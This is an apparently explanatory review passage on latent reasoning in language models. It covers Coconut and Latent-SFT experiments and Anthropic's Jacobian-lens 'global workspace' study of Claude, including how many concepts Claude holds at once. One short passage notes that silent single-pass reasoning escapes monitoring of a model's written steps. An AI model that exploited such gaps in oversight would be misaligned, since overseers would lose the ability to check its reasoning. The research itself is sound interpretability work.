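The gain in accuracy has not held up well either. Wu and colleagues found that QwQ-32B averaged 80.1% across eight benchmarks with Soft Thinking and 82.4% with ordinary sampling, and that two other models also did worse with Soft Thinking. When they added random noise to the weights, so that a different token could dominate, Soft Thinking did better than ordinary reasoning. It may therefore have done worse before mainly because it nearly always followed the most probable token.

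### Removing the thoughts

Fine-tuning a pretrained model with Coconut could teach it to use the thoughts. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and three other small models this way, then removed the thoughts and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. Accuracy on ProsQA fell by at most one percentage point. In GPT-2, the final answer was already the leading concept at the first thought, whereas a model trained on written steps favoured each step in turn. They conclude that the model finds the answer while processing the question and then copies it from thought to thought.

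In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) asked whether the apparent breadth-first search depends on feeding vectors back. They trained a version of GPT-2 on Coconut's schedule but used pause tokens as the thoughts. The probabilities of the candidate nodes changed in the same way as in Coconut, so this pattern is not evidence that successive thoughts carry out a search. They then removed the thoughts from several models, including one trained with CODI, another method for replacing written reasoning with vectors.

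| Model | ProsQA, with and without thoughts | GSM8K, with and without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0%, 97.8% | 35.7%, 7.7% |
| Coconut with training stages mixed | 96.0%, 91.8% | 30.8%, 39.1% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4%, 95.6% | 26.4%, 21.4% |
| CODI | 80.0%, 80.0% | 41.8%, 25.6% |

The arithmetic results show that some fine-tuned models do rely on their thoughts. Aswal and colleagues also copied all the thoughts from one arithmetic problem into a run on another. In the Coconut and CODI models, this moved the output strongly towards the first problem's answer. The same intervention had almost no effect on ProsQA.

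However, the arithmetic thoughts rarely contained two readable intermediate results at once, even though these models need the thoughts for arithmetic. The alternatives are readable mainly in the task that the models can solve without the thoughts.

Experiments that remove the thoughts can underestimate their role, because a model may be able to reach the answer another way. Aswal and colleagues found that greatly strengthening selected directions in the ProsQA thoughts changed Coconut's answers more often than strengthening random directions did. The thoughts can therefore influence the answer, even though the model normally does well without them.

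### Networks trained from scratch

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues obtained a different result when they trained networks from scratch on a simplified ProsQA, following Zhu and colleagues' method. Their main results come from one set of networks, and the averages they report over three training runs are less clear-cut.

| Layers | Main result, with and without thoughts | Average of three runs, with and without thoughts |
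|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5%, 13.8% | 96.0%, 30.9% |
| 4 | 96.2%, 16.0% | 96.9%, 33.2% |
| 8 | 95.2%, 53.0% | 83.4%, 67.9% |
| 12 | 91.2%, 34.1% | 71.7%, 54.4% |

The two-layer networks clearly depended on their continuous thoughts. At intermediate steps, the correct next node had the most weight, but wrong neighbours also had a substantial share. Deeper networks depended on the thoughts less on average, and the results varied widely between runs.

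The fall to 13.8% probably exaggerates how much information the thoughts supply. Choosing between the two candidates at random would score 50%, so without thoughts the network must often output something that isn't a candidate. Replacing the thoughts with those from another puzzle would be a fairer test. Removing all the thoughts also can't show whether each alternative matters. Testing that would require erasing one node from a thought and checking whether only the routes through that node disappear.

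### Why the mixtures disappear

One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to commit to a single token. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave Pythia-1B equal mixtures of random tokens and measured the entropy of its logit-lens predictions. Entropy dropped sharply in the last layers but stayed high in a copy with random weights, and the drop developed gradually during pretraining. Some drop is expected because the last layers have to prepare a prediction of the next token, and it doesn't show that earlier layers had lost the alternatives. Learning from written steps also doesn't always prevent a mixture, since small networks that first learned to solve the puzzles in writing still spread their weight over several nodes after Coconut training.

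Another explanation is that the model uses shortcuts. ProsQA puzzles take at most six steps, and GPT-2 has 12 layers, so one forward pass may be enough to solve them. If so, training does little to favor a search across several continuous thoughts.

The width of the vectors also matters for networks trained from scratch. With about 15 million parameters each, a network with 2 layers and 768 dimensions scored 96.0%, while one with 12 layers and 320 dimensions scored 72.4%. Among two-layer networks, accuracy rose from 67.1% with 128 dimensions to 91.6% with 384, although the graphs had only about 28 nodes. Zhu and colleagues' construction uses at least three dimensions for each token in the vocabulary, or 120 for the 40 tokens here, plus some for position. Some need for width is expected, because a search that keeps many nodes active cannot rely on sparsity to save dimensions.

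### Three or four paths in Latent-SFT

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, report that larger pretrained models can learn to hold several lines of reasoning at once. Their method, Latent-SFT, compresses short stretches of a written solution into weighted averages of token vectors and trains the model to produce these averages itself. With Llama 3.2 1B, Latent-SFT averaged 55.8% accuracy on four sets of school mathematics problems, compared with 53.8% for written reasoning, and its reasoning was 5.5 times shorter. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 73.8% to 79.8% on harder problems. However, the 4,000-token limit probably hurt the written version more, because its reasoning was much longer.

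To count parallel paths, they had GPT-5 write alternative solutions to each problem. At every latent step, they added up the probability that the model gave to the tokens each solution uses at that stage. They averaged the logarithms of these totals over the steps and converted the averages into shares P₁, P₂ and so on, which add up to 1. The effective number of paths is then

N = exp(−Σ Pₘ ln Pₘ)

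N is 1 when one solution has all the support and 4 when four solutions have equal support. N averaged about 3 to 4. Deng and colleagues treat any value above 1.7 as evidence of parallel reasoning. They describe this threshold as roughly a 70/30 split between two paths, but such a split gives 1.84.

The measure can indicate several paths where there is only one, because alternative solutions share many tokens. In one problem, a woman has 16 eggs, uses 3 and then 4, and sells the rest for $2 each. One solution begins with 16 − 4 and another with 3 + 4, but both contain 16, 3, 4, 2 and the answer, 18. A model following either solution would also appear to support the other. Deng and colleagues discarded solutions that were too similar, but their cutoff still allowed a lot of overlap.

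Averaging over the steps also makes the shares more equal. Suppose one solution's tokens get a probability of 0.6 at each of six steps, and another solution's tokens get 0.3. The formula gives shares of 2/3 and 1/3, so N is 1.9. If each step counted as independent evidence, the evidence would favour the first solution by 64 to 1, and N would be 1.08.

Deng and colleagues calculated N from the model's output probabilities and did not intervene on any path. Their result shows that tokens from several solutions are readable, but it doesn't establish that the model uses more than one solution. Researchers could test this by suppressing the tokens unique to one solution and checking whether the model still reaches the answer through another.

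## How many thoughts Claude Sonnet 4.5 holds at once

Ordinary language models aren't trained to pass whole vectors from step to step, but they can still work out some answers without writing down the intermediate steps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for the concepts Claude uses in this unwritten reasoning and estimated how many it can hold at once. They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and drew their questions from a theory of human consciousness.

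### Global workspace theory

Global workspace theory, which dates from Bernard Baars's work in 1988, describes the brain as a collection of specialized processors for functions such as vision, language and movement. These processors work in parallel and mostly in isolation, and people are unaware of what they do. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors. The person can then report it, reason about it and act on it. Smolensky similarly divides the mind into a serial rule interpreter and a parallel intuitive processor.

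The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the human workspace as a bottleneck that limits people to attending to one representation at a time. Part of their evidence is the psychological refractory period: when two signals arrive in quick succession, dealing with the first can delay awareness of the second by hundreds of milliseconds. A parallel process with limited capacity could also produce this delay, as with visual search. Global workspace theory also predicts that entry to the workspace is all-or-none, so an ambiguous stimulus produces one interpretation at a time, not a blend.

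"Conscious" is a functional term here for information that is available for report and reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

### The Jacobian lens

Researchers usually find out what a person is conscious of by asking them to report it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore searched the residual stream for directions that make Claude more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

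A small change to the residual stream at one layer and position affects the top layer's vectors at that position and all later ones. The Jacobian is the table of numbers that converts the small change into the resulting change at the top. It differs from one text to another, so the researchers averaged it over 1,000 passages:

J⁽ˡ⁾ = average of ∂h_top(t′) / ∂h⁽ˡ⁾(t)

The average covers every position t and every position t′ from t onwards. To read a vector h⁽ˡ⁾, they multiply it by this table and then apply the model's usual output step:

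p⁽ˡ⁾ = softmax(U norm(J⁽ˡ⁾h⁽ˡ⁾))

Here U is the output table and norm is the rescaling the model applies before U. The highest-scoring tokens are the words the vector tends to make the model output. Leaving out J⁽ˡ⁾ gives essentially the logit lens from the previous section.

Averaging over many unrelated passages separates a concept from its use in any one text. The "spider" direction might promote "eight" in a question about a spider's legs, but its most consistent effect across passages is to promote "spider".

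Later positions matter because models often retrieve information before they need it. Neel Nanda gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model may retrieve "basketball" at the token "Jordan", although "basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word. A lens limited to the next token could easily miss it.

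The Jacobian lens gives every token in the vocabulary one direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a sum of enough of these directions could produce any vector. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of vectors of the form

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_V v_V

where vᵢ is the direction for token i, V is the size of the vocabulary, no weight aᵢ is negative, and at most k of the weights are above zero. They usually set k to 25 or less. This resembles a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, except that every entry has a word attached from the start.

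The lens is useful only in part of the model. If layers are numbered from 0 (the first) to 100 (the last), its readings are mostly noise before about layer 38 and show little more than the next token after about layer 92. Gurnee and colleagues call the layers in between the workspace.

### Reasoning without writing

When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the vector's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest unchanged, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

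Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 percent earlier in the layers than swapping the answers did, so the model evidently uses the concept before it has the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the swap worked only because the "spider" direction overlaps with the direction for "8".

In a further test, the researchers estimated each intermediate concept's vector without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same concept. Only about 10–15% of this vector's variance lay in the J-space. Swapping that part alone changed the answer as expected on 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the J-space part at its original value, the success rate fell to 6%. This is strong evidence that the answers to these questions depend mostly on the small part the lens can read.

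A workspace should also make one item available to many processes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But the same type of swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. It worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and none of 48 for numbers. Claude may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that the lens doesn't find.

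When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 first at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. All three numbers began rising in the ranking together, so the steps overlap, but they reached the top in the order the calculation requires. Copying activations between runs confirmed that each step matters at the depth where it appears in the lens. Claude's reasoning is therefore partly serial even when it writes nothing down, with later steps finishing in later layers.

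Silent reasoning also matters for oversight, because reading a model's written steps is a useful way to monitor it. In his commentary, Nanda points out that larger and more capable models can do more in a single forward pass, where this kind of monitoring can't detect it.

### What Claude can do without the J-space

To find out what depends on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at every token over a range of layers. They kept the directions for words Claude was about to say, so the test would affect its reasoning and not just its ability to name the answer.

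| Little affected, even by removal over the widest range of layers | Worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 left intact |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Questions that need two steps |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Trivia questions without answer choices |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Summaries and translation |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Analogies and simple ciphers |
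| Picking the odd one out | Sonnets |

Accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Accuracy on school mathematics fell much less when Claude wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written steps store what the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

Claude can represent the same information in two forms, only one of which depends on the J-space. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, Claude answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text.

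Line lengths gave a similar result. As an earlier section described, Claude tracks the number of characters in a line along a curve. When it only had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, no count appeared in the lens. When it had to state the count, numbers appeared, and changing them from the forties to the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same change did not affect where it broke lines.

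Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning, which uses the J-space, and automatic processing, which doesn't. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space. Multiple-choice and trivia questions can test the same facts, for instance, but performance fell only on the trivia questions.

### Twenty-five directions, but fewer ideas

To count the active word directions, Gurnee and colleagues reconstructed activation vectors by adding word directions until the next one helped no more than a random direction would. The median count in the workspace layers was about 25. Together these directions explained less than 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

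The vector also carries information outside the J-space, so a limit on the J-space doesn't limit how many features the whole vector can carry. In one analysis of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, which excluded features that simply promote the next word, at most about 15% of the features lined up closely with a few word directions. Those that didn't were often about syntax or formatting.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, puts the capacity at "a few dozen concepts", but several directions can belong to one idea. For example, after Claude had read only the word "shark" in a list, the lens also showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean".

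Gurnee and colleagues tested capacity with lists of 80 words. At each comma, they counted a word as present if it ranked among the lens's top 25 tokens in at least one workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read were present, even as the list grew. Older words dropped out as new ones arrived. Only one or two were present in a single layer, so Claude seems to gain capacity by keeping different words in different layers.

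When the list came from one category, however, nearly all 80 words were present somewhere in the workspace layers after Claude had read only the first few. Claude could not have been remembering words it had not yet read, so it more likely represented the category, such as animals, through the directions for its members. The figure also depends on combining layers, since no more than 25 words can be in the top 25 of any one layer.

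When the category changed, the old one disappeared quickly. After Claude read eight animals and one colour, colour words dominated the readings. In lists made of four blocks of twenty words, each category faded within a few words of the next one starting. Words from the current category stayed active long after Claude had read them, so a change of topic seems to clear the J-space more than the passing of time does.

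The lists show what Claude keeps active while reading, which may be less than it could hold, because nothing in the test required it to use all the words at once. A word that has left the J-space may also still be available, since attention can retrieve it from the earlier position. A better test of the maximum would use a question whose answer depends on many unrelated words at the same token, with swaps to check that each word affects the answer.

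### A word halfway between two countries

To see whether Claude can keep an ambiguous input open, Gurnee and colleagues gave it a word that was partly one country and partly another. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of two input vectors:

(1 − α)e_B + αe_A

where e_A and e_B are the vectors for the two countries. They used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, and varied α from 0 to 1. At each layer they then measured where the activation lay on the line between the results for the two pure inputs:

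share of A = ⟨h_α − h_B, h_A − h_B⟩ / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers, it rose smoothly with α. From about layer 38, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and jumped between them at a threshold.

An average share of one half could mean that every vector is a mixture, or that half the vectors favour one country and half favour the other. The researchers therefore looked at individual sentences at the most ambiguous value of α. In early layers, most shares were close to one half. About halfway through the model, the shares for the components along the two countries' word directions had mostly settled near 0 or 1, while those for the rest of the activation were often still in between. By the middle of the workspace layers, both had settled near 0 or 1.

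The first measurement doesn't use the Jacobian lens, so the lens can't have created the effect. The result agrees with the experiments on other pretrained models in which one token of a soft mixture soon dominated. It resembles the all-or-none entry that global workspace theory predicts, although Dehaene and Naccache still want a test with a stimulus of gradually increasing strength, such as an image with varying contrast.

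The experiment doesn't show that Claude can never hold two alternatives at once. Claude never receives a blend of two words in normal use, and only one of the countries could have been the word in that place. By contrast, Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active before it began the second line of its couplet. How quickly a model settles on one alternative may depend on whether the alternatives are readings of one input or options for a later output.

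### Two tasks at the same time

Claude can, to some extent, hold one thing in mind while doing another, as people can. Gurnee and colleagues told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top word in several layers was "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared at that point and "seven" a few layers later. The output was just the copied sentence.

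They then gave it two silent tasks at once, either two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or one concept and the calculation. Wherever a word related to one task was among the lens's top ten, they checked whether a word related to the other was too. For comparison, they took the second task's readings from a separate prompt with only that task, to show how often both would appear together if neither affected the other.

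| Silent tasks | Chance that the second is present where the first is | Chance if neither affected the other |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| One concept and the calculation | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Two concepts could be present at the same token almost as often as if they were independent, but a calculation and a concept mostly appeared at different tokens. In one example, fruit words appeared partway through "crookedly" and the result of the calculation appeared at "on". The calculation's answer reached the lens's top five somewhere in the response in 95% of trials when the calculation was the only silent task, and in 72% when there was also a concept.

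Words about arithmetic might push fruit words off a top-ten list without weakening them. This probably isn't the main explanation, because two concepts also compete for the same ten places, yet they appear together much more often than arithmetic and fruit do.

Both tasks usually appear somewhere in the sentence, so the result is closer to taking turns than to a strict bottleneck. The experiment measured what the lens can detect, not whether Claude could answer correctly. The researchers also didn't change one concept and measure the effect on the other, so the experiment doesn't show that Claude was using both.

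### Disagreement about the limit

Dehaene and Naccache suspected from the start that 25 was too high, because many of the words describe different aspects of the same thing. They now estimate one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total. They think the ambiguity and dual-task results suggest limited capacity, but it is unclear whether the limits resemble those of the human workspace.

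The count could also be too low. Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, argue in their invited commentary that the lens misses concepts with no single-token name. However, it has separate directions for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien", which may all express one concept. Butlin and his colleagues are convinced that Claude has a privileged set of representations, but not that these form one unified workspace. If the representations don't, a single figure for capacity may not mean much.

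Gurnee and colleagues list single-token names among the main limits of their method. They also note that the lens gives a list of words without showing how they relate. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show which number belongs to which animal, which is the binding problem again. They can't interpret some readings. They don't know whether the early layers lack such content or the lens fails to read it there, and they can't yet explain how a concept enters the J-space.

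Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried to reproduce the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using an advance draft from Anthropic. According to Nanda's commentary, the core claims held up, but the results were uneven. Swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and instructing the model to think about something worked moderately well. On two-step questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, possibly because the questions were too easy. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks may be because of mistakes in the replication or because the model is weaker. The LessWrong post *J lens a failed replication on GPT 2* reports a failure on a much older and smaller model.

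Nanda thinks there is compelling evidence that models store intermediate results in such a space, but he is less convinced by some of the finer claims about its structure, including those about capacity. The replications he lists don't include the word lists, the blended countries or the dual tasks.
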